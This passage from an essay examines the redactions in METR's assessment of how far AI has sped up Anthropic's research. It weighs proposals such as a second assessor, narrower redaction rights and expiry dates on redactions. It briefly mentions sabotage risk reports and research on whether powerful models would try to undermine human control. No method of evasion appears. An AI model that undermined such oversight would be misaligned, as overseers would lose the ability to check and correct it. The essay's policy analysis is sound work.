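This is a good argument for withholding a training method that a competitor could copy. It is less convincing for withholding evidence about how large the speedup is or how reliable a measurement is, unless those details also reveal the method. Readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence is of each kind. Publishing the headline also doesn't prove that Anthropic would allow bad news to be published, since investors might be pleased to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast.

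Readers can still look at benchmark results for released models and ask whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence it describes. But Mowshowitz notes that the results for released models alone could also be explained by one model being a big step forward, with no change in the underlying pace. The case for a lasting acceleration relies partly on scores from unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. They also can't confirm METR's finding that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, because Anthropic treats information about its computing power as commercially sensitive.

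METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. This ambiguity makes the missing evidence more important, because readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty in reporting.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, had made a broader argument for openness six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that research on losing control of AI is too new for assessors to "verify" or "audit" much. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can often keep the underlying records private because they apply standards that other accountants understand. AI assessors are still working out their standards, and other researchers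 can't help improve them without seeing the evidence.

### Can a second assessor make up for the redactions?

Under one compromise, the developer could redact only narrowly defined secrets, the assessor would state whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions, and a second assessor would see the unredacted evidence. Charnock and colleagues propose the first two measures. The November assessment is a good test of whether all three would be enough.

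Narrower redaction rights would probably have helped only a little in this case. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, which is much too broad, but its stated reason for redacting would also have been valid under a rule that protected only trade secrets. Those secrets largely overlapped with the most informative evidence. A narrow rule would be more useful for preventing the redaction of embarrassing facts that have no value to a competitor, such as a flag that nobody read for a week.

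METR said that the redactions mattered, which kept readers from mistaking the public evidence for the whole case. Giving two estimates, one from all the evidence and one from only the published part, could have been even more useful. Suppose an assessor estimates a speedup of 1.3 to 3 from all the evidence, and 1 to 3 from the published part. Readers would learn that the hidden evidence mainly rules out the possibility of no acceleration. The developer might object if the difference revealed a secret, but two broad ranges usually wouldn't reveal much.

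METR has already acted as a second reader for Anthropic's own reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR also covered the redactions to the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. A second reader can correct a misleading public statement without publishing the private evidence in full.

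The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the confidential version, Anthropic's best estimate was slightly under two. The company suspected that this was an overestimate but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the confidential version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

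METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

The second reader's instructions need to cover omissions as well as visible redactions. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, although the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A developer could therefore avoid scrutiny by omitting evidence from a report instead of redacting it.

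A second assessor of METR's November report could judge whether each redaction protects a secret, which might take a technically skilled reader a few days. A second assessor could also judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR spent roughly 27 person-weeks on the assessment, so repeating all of it would take a lot of work, but a small team could rerun the main calculations and reread the interview notes in much less time.

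The benefit of a second assessor depends on how independently it thinks. If each of two assessors has a one in five chance of misreading the evidence, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 4 per cent of the time. If the second repeats the first's mistake half the time, the figure rises to 10 per cent. Two small nonprofits with similar methods and many shared contacts might well repeat each other's mistakes. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute might be a better choice, particularly if the developer had no say in choosing it.

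Anthropic could reasonably object to letting more people see its most valuable secrets. But one or two more readers in the same supervised room would add little risk compared with the many employees who already know those secrets. The developer could have the second reader sign the same confidentiality terms, as long as the reader could still say publicly that they disagree.

This arrangement would give the public a better reason to trust METR's conclusions, but it wouldn't answer Cotra's complaint, since most researchers still couldn't examine the evidence or suggest a better interpretation. An expiry date on redactions would help. Anthropic's training methods from October 2026 will probably be much less useful to competitors after a year or two. The company could then release the evidence unless it explained to the second assessor why a particular secret was still dangerous. Researchers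 could also compare METR's forecasts with what had happened since.
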